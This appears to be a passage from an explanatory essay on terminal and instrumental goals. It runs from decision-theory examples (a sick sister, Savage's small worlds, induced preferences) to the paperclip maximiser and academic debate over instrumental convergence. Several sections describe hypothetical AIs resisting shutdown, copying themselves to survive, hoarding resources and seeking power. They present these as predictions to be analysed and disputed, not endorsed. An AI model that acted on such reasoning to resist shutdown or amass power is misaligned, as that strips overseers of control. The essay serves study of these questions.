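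But her recovery adds exactly 1 in both columns. If the Earth were going to be swallowed whatever he did, he would still give her the penicillin, because it raises her chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.9. Unlike car keys, which lose their value when the shop has no chocolate, her recovery is a terminal goal that is outweighed by something more important.

Giving the sister penicillin can also be worth a risk to the Earth if the risk is small enough. Suppose the drug has some probability *p* of causing a black hole, whether or not she recovers. Giving it adds 0.6 to expected utility by improving her chance of living and subtracts 1000 × *p* by endangering the Earth. The brother should give it if *p* is less than 0.0006. Someone who gave the Earth a utility of a billion would accept only a much smaller risk.

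One reader objected that "not dying of this infection" is a poor description of what the brother wants, since he would not be satisfied if something else killed her instead. If he would see no point in a recovery that gave her only another hour, then her recovery is a means, and the terminal goal is the years of life she would have afterwards. This would change the entries in the table, but her life would still be a terminal goal.

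### One utility function, many goals

Another reader thought the distinction was useless. They argued that utility belongs to whole outcomes, and there are too many slightly different outcomes for anyone to consider, so everything we can reason about is instrumental.

It is true that the table gives utilities only to complete outcomes. No cell contains the sister alone or the Earth alone. But we can still see from the four numbers that the brother cares about both. The whole table follows from a short formula:

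U = 1 × (she recovers) + 1000 × (the Earth survives)

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. This single utility function contains two terminal goals, but he could have many more. If he cared about thirty separate things, each of which might or might not happen, there would be over a billion possible outcomes, but thirty numbers would be enough to give every one a utility. He could then reason about a terminal goal by thinking about just one of the thirty things.

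The formula also shows why penicillin is not among his goals. We could add a column to the table for whether the sister took the drug, which would double the number of outcomes without changing any utility. If everything else is equal, an outcome in which she recovers after taking penicillin is worth the same as one in which she recovers without it. More generally, we can test whether an agent cares about a feature of an outcome for its own sake by changing that feature and holding everything else fixed, including whatever the feature would normally cause. If the utility changes, the agent cares about the feature for its own sake; otherwise, any value the feature has must come from what it leads to.

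The test needs care when goals interact. Someone who loves hearing a violin and a piano together may have no interest in hearing either alone. Taking away the violin while holding the piano fixed lowers her utility only if the piano is playing. Listing the violin as a separate terminal goal would be misleading, because the duet is what she wants for its own sake. In such cases utilities don't simply add up, and there may be several reasonable ways to divide them into goals.

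### The mother and the truck

Yudkowsky used his simple formula to answer an old argument for selfishness. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind. On this view, a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness she gets from believing he is well. But a mother may push her son out of the way of a truck and die in his place, which won't make her happy. The philosopher answers that she still valued that choice above the others, and acted because of the importance she attached to it.

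Yudkowsky called this a *type error*, a programming term for supplying one type of data where a program needs another. In the formula, utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, as temperature and wind speed do. The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes the mother wants. When the example refuted it, he switched to the expected utility of her action, which is high for any action a maximiser chooses, whatever she wants.

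Suppose her son's life is worth 10 to her and her own is worth 4. If she pushes him, he has a 0.9 chance of living and she will certainly die. If she stands still, he will die and she will live.

EU(push him) = 0.9 × 10 = 9  
EU(stand still) = 4

She pushes him. The 9 measures how good the action is as a way of getting what she wants. It comes entirely from her son's chance of living and isn't something extra she gets by pushing him.

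If she counted the expected utility of pushing him, *x*, as an extra good in each outcome, *x* would have to equal 9 + *x*, which is impossible. If she counted only half of it, *x* would equal 9 + *x*/2, so *x* would be 18. The expected utility of standing still would likewise rise from 4 to 8. All her expected utilities would double and her choice would stay the same, so the extra "importance" doesn't explain why she made it.

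To act to save her son, the mother has to imagine him alive. Her choice therefore depends on something in her mind, which may give the argument for selfishness some support. But the outcome she imagines is that her son is alive, which is different from her believing that he is, and a utility function can rank the two differently.

The same confusion can arise about events. Once the sister's infection has cleared, the brother's expected utility is 1, and the utility of her living is also 1. His expected utility is an average over what may follow, whereas the utility of her living is what her life is worth to him. A philosopher who commented on the post thought this distinction answered colleagues who, like Richard Jeffrey, assign values to any proposition and not only to complete states of the world. Every proposition has an expected value, but that does not mean the agent cares about it the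 way she cares about outcomes. Jeffrey's followers could reply that no description of the world is quite complete, so every value is an average of some kind. They would then need another way to separate ends from means, such as the test of changing one feature and holding the rest fixed.

None of this proves that people are unselfish. One reader offered a version of the selfish theory without the type error, in which the mother may expect so much grief and guilt if her son dies that she would rather be dead. Her utility function is then over her own states of mind, with 0 for being dead, −5 for a life of grief and 4 for a happy life. This mother also pushes her son out of the way, because 0 is more than −5.

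The two mothers would act differently if each could avoid the grief by taking a pill that made her forget she ever had a son. The selfish mother would take it and let the truck hit him, since a happy life is worth 4 to her and death is worth 0. The other mother would refuse, because the pill would do nothing for her son.

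## The language course: outcomes that are means to something else

The penicillin calculation stopped at whether the sister lived or died, although her survival may itself be a means to the years ahead of her. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) argued that we stop short in this way in nearly every decision. In his example, Jones can buy either a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep his money. He knows what he will own after each choice, but its value to him depends on later events. The convertible is fragile, and will only be worth having if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. He will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money, and he will be glad he bought one if prices rise sharply.

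Savage called a simplified decision of this kind a *small world*. The *grand world* contains everything that matters to the person. An outcome in the small world is an action in the grand world, since its results still depend on facts that the small world leaves out. For example, Jones treats owning the convertible as an outcome when he talks to the dealer, although how that turns out over the year ahead is still uncertain.

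### Looking before you leap

In principle, Jones could avoid small worlds by making a single decision about how to live, with instructions for every situation that might arise. Savage's formal theory treats any chain of decisions in this way. In another of his examples, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. If he breaks the sixth into the bowl and it spoils the rest, he will have to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage dealt with this later decision by listing more actions at the start, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

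He summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to follow the first proverb fully, because nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possibility, but he still made it the subject of his theory. He argued that people who follow the second proverb limit their attention to a world small enough for them to apply the first one within it. He could not give a general rule for choosing such a world, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

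### When a small world misleads

Savage worried that a small world could seem satisfactory but still conflict with the grand world. He proved that someone's choices in a small world can satisfy all his axioms but imply probabilities that differ from the ones she really holds. His example uses calculus, but Jones's convertible can show the same thing.

Suppose Jones thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his employer will let him take the long holiday. The convertible is worth 9 to him if he gets the holiday and 3 if he doesn't, so it is worth 6 on average. Somebody offers him a ticket that wins the convertible if he gets the holiday, or one that wins it if he doesn't.

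EU(ticket that wins with the holiday) = 0.5 × 9 = 4.5  
EU(ticket that wins without it) = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Suppose an observer describes the prize only as "a convertible", with a utility of 6. Jones values the holiday ticket at 4.5, three quarters of the car's value, so the observer concludes that Jones thinks he has a 75 per cent chance of getting the holiday. The observer can't detect the mistake from Jones's choices between tickets, because the implied probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, add up to 1. In general, the implied probability of an event is its real probability multiplied by the prize's average value if the event happens and divided by the prize's average value overall (with winning nothing set at 0).

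The two probabilities agree if the value of the prize does not depend on the event. Savage thought we could usually rely on this with an ordinary lottery, since the numbers on the tickets have no other effect on the winner's life. He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but he could find no practical test for it that did not require knowing a great deal about the grand world, and he called this "ground for caution".

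Winning a thousand dollars is an opportunity to choose among many purchases. Savage suggested simplifying, at least to begin with, by replacing each such set of options with the best one in it. This works if the winner can choose after learning what he has won. If he has to choose earlier, he may not be able to take the best option for each prize.

### Paris or Rome

Suppose a ministry will send a diplomat to either Paris or Rome. She has to enrol in a language course now, and has time for only one. She likes the two cities equally and cares only about whether she will speak the local language when she arrives.

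| | French course | Italian course |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 10 |

If she knows she is going to Paris, she learns French and gets 10. If she knows she is going to Rome, she learns Italian and also gets 10. Now suppose the ministry will toss a coin after she has enrolled.

EU(French course) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5  
EU(Italian course) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

The coin toss is worth only 5 to her, although each of its results would have been worth 10 if she had known about it in advance. If we look only at postings, her preferences break the independence axiom. She likes Paris and Rome equally. Mixing a half chance of Rome into each turns Paris into the coin toss and leaves Rome as it was. Under the axiom, she should still be indifferent, but she now much prefers Rome. If Paris with French were worth 11 instead of 10, the mixing would reverse her preference, because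 she would prefer Paris to Rome but Rome to the coin toss.

No utilities for the two cities can fit these preferences. If Paris and Rome have the same utility, any lottery between them must have that utility too. But the table gives utilities to complete outcomes, each a city and a language, and the diplomat follows the expected utility formula for those. Unlike either certain posting, the coin toss leaves her with a half chance of arriving in a city whose language she can't speak.

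### Induced preferences

Economists call her ranking of the postings an *induced preference*, because it derives from her preferences over complete outcomes. Let *p* be a lottery over cities, *c* a city and *a* a course. The lottery's value to her is what she can expect from it if she picks the best course:

V(p) = max over a of Σ p(c) × U(c, a)

If she had already settled on a course, this would be an ordinary expected utility, and mixing two lotteries would average their values. But she has to pick one course for the whole mixture, and she could always do at least as well by picking separately for each lottery. The value of a mixture is therefore never higher than the average value of its parts, and it is lower whenever no single course is best for all of them.

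Early work on this subject concerned money. Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, considered people who must make spending decisions before they know what a lottery will pay. Bordley (1988) noted in *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* that the utility of a lottery to such a person does not equal its expected utility. Kreps and Porteus, in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (1979, reprinted in 2013), and Machina, in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984), developed the theory further.

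The effect occurs only if the person has to make a choice before the uncertainty ends and the best choice depends on the result. She doesn't have to like the results equally. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, give the example of a student who will go to one of two schools, A or B, and has to choose a house near one of them. She prefers school B wherever she lives. Suppose going to B is worth 10 if she lives near it and 8 if she lives near A, while going to A is worth 6 if she lives near it and 4 if she lives near B. If the schools are equally likely and she has to buy a house before she knows which one she will attend, either house gives her an expected utility of 7. If she could find out first, her expected utility would be 8.

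### If the coin comes first

Suppose the ministry tosses the coin before the diplomat enrols. She takes French if the posting is Paris and Italian if it is Rome, so she gets 10 either way. The coin toss is now worth as much as a certain posting, and her preferences over postings satisfy independence again. Learning the result before she enrols is worth 5 to her, and all of that value is instrumental.

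People may also want to know early for its own sake. *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) distinguishes the planning value of early news about income from a purely psychological preference for early news. Ergin and Sarver illustrate the difference with the example of a woman who may get a promotion in several years. If she learns now that she will get it, she can borrow against her future salary and spend more today. If she can neither save nor borrow, the news won't change her spending, but she may still want to know.

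Her wish to know could still be instrumental, even though it may now look like a terminal goal. She might want to prepare herself mentally, or to buy furniture that suits her future income. Ergin and Sarver proved that any preference for early news that satisfies their axioms can be represented as if the person took some hidden action after hearing the news. An observer who sees only which lotteries she prefers therefore can't tell whether she wants the news for its own sake.

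The reason students want to know their school early can affect what would help them. If they want to know so they can choose a house, the authorities can help by assigning places sooner. But some students may only want to avoid the effort of comparing schools that turn out to have no place for them. Assigning places sooner would not help these students if everyone still had to submit a ranking at the same time. They would need to find out which schools had a place for them before ranking any.

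### Incoherent about money, coherent about everything

The axioms apply to preferences over complete outcomes. Money, jobs and other resources are usually means to other things, so a perfectly rational person's preferences over them can break the axioms. Even the Allais preferences, a pair of choices between gambles on a hundred tickets that breaks independence, can arise this way.

Suppose a woman has entered a lottery that will be drawn next month, and she has to decide today whether to book a holiday that she can pay for only if she wins. If she books it and wins nothing, she will be badly in debt.

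| | Wins $2500 | Wins $2400 | Wins nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the holiday | 30 | 29 | −100 |
| Doesn't book | 25 | 24 | 0 |

For each gamble, she books the holiday only if that gives her a higher expected utility than not booking. The next table also shows her expected utility if the draw came before she decided.

| Gamble | Draw after booking | Draw before booking |
|---|---|---|
| $2400 for certain | 29 | 29 |
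| 33 tickets pay $2500, 66 pay $2400, one pays nothing | 28.04 | 29.04 |
| 34 tickets pay $2400, the rest nothing | 8.16 | 9.86 |
| 33 tickets pay $2500, the rest nothing | 8.25 | 9.90 |

If the draw is late, she takes the certain $2400 in the first pair and the $2500 tickets in the second, which is Allais's pattern. Certainty is useful to her because it lets her book without risking debt. If the draw is early, she takes the gamble in the first pair and still takes the $2500 tickets in the second, so her choices satisfy independence. Most people who give Allais's answers probably have no such booking in mind, so this may not explain their choices. But her case means that we can't infer irrationality from the pattern alone.

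Hidden actions can make beliefs look incoherent too. In *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Milne and Kelsey considered a person who satisfies Savage's axioms but can secretly influence the probabilities. To an outsider, her probabilities may seem not to add up to 1. Suppose the diplomat has a 90 per cent chance of speaking French by Christmas if she studies and no chance if she doesn't, and that she doesn't mind studying. She would pay up to 90p for a bet that pays £1 if she speaks French by then. She would also pay up to £1 for a bet that pays £1 if she doesn't, because she could skip her classes. Somebody who didn't know about the studying might conclude that her probabilities for the two outcomes are 0.9 and 1.

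A bookmaker couldn't exploit her by selling her both bets for £1.80, even though only one of them can pay. Once she has bought the bet on speaking French, the other raises her expected winnings by only 10p, from 90p to £1, so she won't pay more than that for it. Milne and Kelsey showed more generally that such preferences do not expose a person to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In a later version, *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors*, Kelsey and Milne (1999) added a second person who can also act in secret, and found that this may make the first person seem averse to uncertainty, even if the second is very likely to help.

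Hidden choices can explain only some odd preferences, which limits how far we could abuse this defence by inventing them. Having to choose before learning the result can make a coin toss worth less than the average of its results, but never more. If the diplomat preferred the toss to either city for certain, we would need another explanation, such as that she enjoys suspense. We would also need another explanation if her preferences over postings still violated independence when she learned the result before enrolling in the language course.

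### Are any goals terminal in every frame?

"Paris with French" is not a complete outcome either. The diplomat presumably wants to speak the local language so that she can do her job and make friends, and her success at both will depend on many other things. If we include them, the 10 in the table becomes an expected utility, like the 6 for Jones's convertible. Savage suspected that an outcome with no uncertainty left is an idealisation we may never get close to.

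*Making decisions in large worlds* draws a stronger conclusion from Savage's proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. The paper argues that Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility with personal probabilities, is valid only in small worlds and that large ones need something else.

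Which outcomes a decision table treats as ends depends on its *frame*, meaning the set of possibilities that someone includes in a particular decision. An analyst who stops at postings will treat Paris as an end, and one who goes a step further will treat it as a means to using French. But the diplomat's terminal goals don't depend on the analyst's frame, even if real agents never consider complete outcomes. Suppose everyone in Paris spoke perfect English, and learning French would make no difference to her work or her friendships. If she would still want to speak it, and for no further reason, speaking French is one of her terminal goals. If she wouldn't, it was only a means, even if a table lists it as an outcome.

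The objection has more force if she has no settled answer to that question. She may never have thought about wanting French apart from needing it, and her answer might depend on how the question was worded. In that case we can say what she treats as an end in her present decision, but there may be no further fact about whether she wants French for its own sake.

Even if there is such a fact, it can be hard to discover. If she still wants French when its usual benefits are missing, she may expect some other benefit that we haven't thought to remove.

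## The paperclip maximiser: from ultimate goal to subgoals

We may never find out what the diplomat wants for its own sake, but we can decide what an imaginary agent wants. The *paperclip maximiser* is an imaginary AI whose utility function is the number of paperclips. It values steel, factories and its own survival only if they lead to more paperclips.

The goal is simple, but the plan for achieving it could be very long. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an article on a reference site about AI and mathematics, describes such a plan. The utility function, U₀, counts the paperclips in the whole history of the universe. (To be exact, it counts "paperclip-seconds", so a paperclip that lasts twice as long is worth twice as much.) Below U₀ is a chain of subgoals, each a step towards the ones above it. The article's examples include:

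- W₁: get matter under its control
- W₂: explore the universe to find matter
- W₃: build interstellar probes
- W₁₀: gather all the materials for a probe in one place
- W₂₀: lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart that carries titanium
- W₂₅: move the left controller upward

A real plan would branch. A probe might need both an engine and a hull, and the agent might get titanium either by mining or by recycling. For simplicity, Arbital gives each goal only one subgoal. None of these subgoals appears in U₀, so each has only instrumental value, like the sister's penicillin.

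### Matter the agent can use

The article distinguishes two versions of the first subgoal. The bare version, W₁′, is to get matter under the agent's control, whether or not the agent can make paperclips from it. The conditioned version, W₁, is a part of W₁′ for which E[U₀ | W₁], the expected number of paperclips once the agent has achieved W₁, is large. Similarly, ripping off the car door with a steam shovel achieves only the bare version of "get into the car".

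Suppose the agent owns machines that bend steel into paperclips weighing a gram each, and it can get more steel in three ways.

| Way of getting steel | Steel at first | Steel it keeps | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy it with spare cash | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 100 million |
| Sell the machines for good and spend the money on steel | 300 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 0 |
| Steal it, and lose everything to the police the same day | 800 tonnes | 0 | 0 |

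All three achieve W₁′, and theft brings in the most steel at first, but only buying steel with spare cash achieves W₁. Every lower subgoal has a similar condition. The agent has to look for matter without preventing itself from controlling it or turning it into paperclips, and it has to build probes without interfering with any of these steps.

### When a step can ignore the ultimate goal

The agent seldom has to think about paperclips when it chooses an action. If it had to do so every time it moved a lever, it would get very little done. Once it has decided to lay rails to a certain place, it can compare ways of laying them by cost, speed and strength, without considering what the titanium is for. This works as long as the options affect the higher goals only through those features.

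It stops working if the options include something with much wider effects. Arbital's example is building an independent superintelligence whose only goal is to lay train tracks. The new machine might lay the next 20 sets of rails very quickly, but it would then go on laying track with steel that could have become paperclips. The planner therefore has to either exclude such options when choosing a low step or check their distant consequences. The range of options the planner considers for a step matters more than how far down the chain the step comes.

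Chess programs face a similar problem. A programmer could write competing subprograms, such as one that always protects the queen and another that always tries to control the centre, and let them bid for the right to move. According to the article, this has not been the most efficient way to play. The queen-protecting subprogram, for example, would have bid against Carlsen's winning sacrifice.

### Would a hoarder do better?

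Arbital's analysis replies to an objection to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. According to the objection, an agent that wanted resources for their own sake would always be much better at getting them than one that wanted them to make paperclips. If so, the agents capable enough to matter in the real world would all want resources for their own sake, even if intelligent paperclip maximisers were possible in principle.

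The table gives the objection some support, since a hoarder would sell the machines and end up with three times as much steel. But the hoarder also has to reject the theft, because it would then lose the steel. It too needs conditioned subgoals, and it has to stop thousands of small steps from interfering with one another. The article argues that any competent agent does this constantly, since otherwise it couldn't win a game of Go, build a factory or cross a room without tangling its limbs. Adding paperclips to the end of the chain gives the planner one more thing to check. Most of its effort still goes into working out how to build a probe, which is equally hard for both agents.

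This reply assumes that the extra check needs little computation compared with the rest of the planning. That is plausible for paperclips. Even a human can tell steel that an agent can use from steel that it can't, and a superintelligence could do as much thinking as a human brain with trivial effort. A more complicated goal might need more checking. An agent that wanted a flourishing future, for example, might have to make sure that none of the computations it ran were sentient. The article supposes that this might add 5 per cent to the computation required, and answers that the agent should accept the increase, because building helpers that needed less computation but hoarded resources and never gave them back would defeat the purpose.

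That settles what the agent should do, but the objection was about which agents would win. Suppose two competing agents start with equal resources, and the extra 5 per cent means that one takes 105 days to double its resources while the hoarder takes 100. After 2,100 days the hoarder has doubled its resources 21 times and its rival 20 times, so the hoarder has twice as much. A small handicap could therefore matter in a long, close race. But the paperclip maximiser's handicap should be much smaller than 5 per cent. It can also delay making paperclips for as long as expanding would lead to more paperclips in the end, and during that time it would behave almost exactly like a hoarder.

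### Why different goals share subgoals

If the agent wanted staples instead of paperclips, hardly anything in the chain from W₁ to W₂₅ would change. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains this with Aristotle's *hypothetical necessity*, the idea that if an end is to come about, certain conditions must be in place first. Very different ends can require the same conditions. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that would serve a wide range of terminal goals.

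Two writers made this idea prominent in AI safety. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would try to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. His favourite example is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that if the robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an article on his website, adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. It might also make copies of itself and spread them out so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would usually still want to survive, since it would be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

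The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in 2003. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he lists five convergent goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, improving technology and acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its final goals unchanged. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent might struggle to resist. For example, nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one helps people with many different goals, mostly by keeping them out of trouble.

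Bostrom also describes exceptions. An agent with access to good advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. Agents with powerful rivals, or without efficient ways to gather and use resources, may lose more than they gain by expanding. His strongest predictions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

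His definition says that a convergent goal raises the chances that the agent will achieve its final goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The paperclip maximiser illustrates the difficulty, since it never finishes achieving its goal and only does better or worse at it. It would prefer a 1 per cent chance of a billion paperclips, an average of ten million, to a guaranteed thousand, even though the guaranteed thousand gives it a better chance of having any paperclips at all.

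### Power in a random agent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the idea. An agent moves through a tree of possible events. It picks a branch at each *choice node*, fixed probabilities determine the branch at each *chance node*, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know what it wants, so the model draws its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, must not rule out any pattern of utilities, and must give the agent some preference between outcomes. A subgoal is convergent in the main sense if such an agent is more likely than not to choose it, however the draw is otherwise specified.

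"Power" here means the range of outcomes an agent can bring about from its position, and the range of probabilities it can give them. It need not involve control over anyone else. If everyone in a group of friends ordering a pizza would accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another. In the simplest, the first position offers everything the second does and something more. For example, suppose one branch leads to staples, while another lets the agent choose between staples and paperclips. Half of all random agents prefer paperclips (ignoring those that like both equally), so they take the second branch. The other half can get staples either way, so they pick a branch at random. So three quarters of the agents choose the branch with more power.

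A stronger kind of power lets the agent make any outcome it chooses more likely than it could before. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can make any one of them 60 per cent likely, with 20 per cent for each of the others. With more money, it could make whichever one it prefers 80 per cent likely, with 10 per cent for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three would want the money, and would accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it.

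The remaining two definitions compare positions by how wide their range of options is, regardless of which outcomes it contains. A choice between paperclips and pins then gives more power than staples alone, and two thirds of random agents would prefer it, because an agent's favourite of the three is twice as likely to be in the pair as to be staples. In some cases, though, only half of random agents prefer the position with the wider range, unless it also extends the options in every direction.

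Survival fits the simplest definition. A dead agent can't affect anything, so a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can make any one of them 50 per cent likely, leaving each of the other three with a one-in-six chance.

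| Agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers A, while the one that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome, so it prefers B. If we don't know which kind is more common, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

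Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may have little predictive value. The main exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any expected utility maximiser, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted, unless it could already expect to do very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet life, the theory has much less predictive value.

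### Biases, not guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. Sia can care about how she reaches a result as well as about the result itself, so getting paperclips by seizing a steelworks and getting them by buying steel are different outcomes, each with its own random value. In a single choice between two acts, both are equally likely to be the rational one, even if one brings in more resources.

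Gallow does find three biases. All else equal, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, or give her more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes. A new one comes up each day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a 10 per cent chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she will wait. Yet she has only a 10 per cent chance of ending up with any particular prize.

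A bias towards more choices is also not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. This doesn't contradict Tarsney's point about survival, which compares being alive with being dead and leaves out what the agent might give up to stay alive. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

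### What helps one goal may harm another

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can't infer what an agent will pursue from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he makes the same point about survival. Staying in operation might conflict with some of an agent's goals, such as respecting what people want, even if it would help achieve another, so what matters is whether it serves the agent's goals as a whole.

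The paperclip maximiser has no other goals to protect, so the objection doesn't apply to it. For other agents, the best reply is that a utility function already includes everything the agent cares about. Tarsney's random agents may have any number of goals, and his results apply to the whole set. Some agents might object to power-seeking itself, but Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power-seeking than to like it.

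However, we may know more than that. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, a capable AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might not easily have ended up with bad values. Tarsney accepts that he has given no argument that real AIs will have anything like random goals. We can still use his model to work out what to expect if training leaves us ignorant of an agent's goals, but to find out whether it does, we have to look at training itself.

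Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state that leads to no others. He replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Tarsney's simplest argument for survival avoids this problem because it relies only on the fact that a living agent can also do nothing, not on counting states.

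### How far will it go?

Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad therefore distinguishes the claim that an agent would pursue power from the claim that it would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, which needs a much stronger argument. Gallow likewise says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

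Bostrom's best reply is that a superintelligence might need very little effort to acquire more resources. Once it could build a probe that copied itself, it could colonise a large part of the universe with one successful launch. Even an agent that only wanted 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources, because it could use them to check that it really had made 32.

Suppose having exactly 32 good paperclips has a utility of 1, the agent is 99 per cent sure that it has them, and each check (with any repairs) removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to expected utility, the second 0.0009, the third 0.00009 and the fourth 0.000009. The agent never stops if checking itself doesn't reduce utility, but it stops after three checks if each one reduces utility by 0.00001. The prediction of endless expansion therefore depends on this reduction being practically zero.

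Gallow objects that we can't assume this about an agent whose desires we don't know, since a cost is just something the agent doesn't want. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, might hate to take a break. This is a good answer if we know nothing about the agent. But if we stipulate that it cares only about the final number of paperclips, as a simple maximiser does, then a break is a cost only to the extent that it reduces that number. Such an agent could have a reason to expand without limit.

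### Agents without one overriding goal

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that any intelligent agent could work like the paperclip maximiser. Evolution gave people and other animals many separate values, such as hunger, fear and concern for others. These often conflict, and different ones dominate in different situations. Someone who is very hungry eats freely, and only when she is less hungry does she remember that she wanted to lose weight. Heylighen thinks this makes people more adaptable and keeps them from taking any one value to extremes.

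He argues that language models are similar, because they learn many human values from text. A model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would not suggest using human flesh, even if this were technically possible. Each step of its plan has to be a plausible continuation of what came before, so the goal of making paperclips would set the plan's topic without determining every step.

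One utility function can combine many goals, as the brother's did with his sister and the Earth, but this answers only part of the objection. If an agent's priorities change with the situation in a way that no single utility function fits, Tarsney's theorems don't apply to it. He calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption, and is sceptical of the argument that sufficiently optimised agents must satisfy it. But he expects developers to make AI systems more like goal-directed agents, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself could be worth a lot of money.

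Heylighen also argues that an agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, software bugs and much else, as well as how its solutions affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but introduces the risk of rust. He concludes that no computer could search all the possibilities, even if it used every particle in the universe.

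This rules out a perfect maximiser, but an agent could pursue paperclips without being perfect. It would only need to deal with obstacles that seemed worth the trouble, and it could lay rails without thinking about termites at the factory. Chess programs can't search every line of play, but they still beat every human. Heylighen would answer that chess has fixed rules and the real world does not, so extra computation helps much less there. That is a reason to expect an AI's long plans to go wrong more often than its chess, but a weaker reason to think it would not want resources, since spare steel and money are useful to an agent that can't foresee what it will need.

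## The restaurant kitchen: do instrumental goals bring restraint?

If almost any agent can use steel and money, a powerful AI might take them from everyone else. John Wentworth and David Lorell were more hopeful in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (January 2025), arguing that an agent that wants something only as a means has reasons for restraint that it would lack if it wanted the same thing as an end.

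In the first example, someone wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is ready and the leftover eggs and milk end up on the floor. But if he first has to go out for cocoa, smashing the eggs in his hurry to leave might leave him unable to bake the cake.

Say the shop is about to close. If he rushes, he has a 95 per cent chance of getting the cocoa but a 30 per cent chance of knocking over his only eggs. If he takes care, the eggs are safe and he has a 90 per cent chance of getting the cocoa. He would rush if cocoa were all he wanted, but he needs both for the cake, so he takes care.

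P(cake if he rushes) = 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665  
P(cake if he takes care) = 0.9

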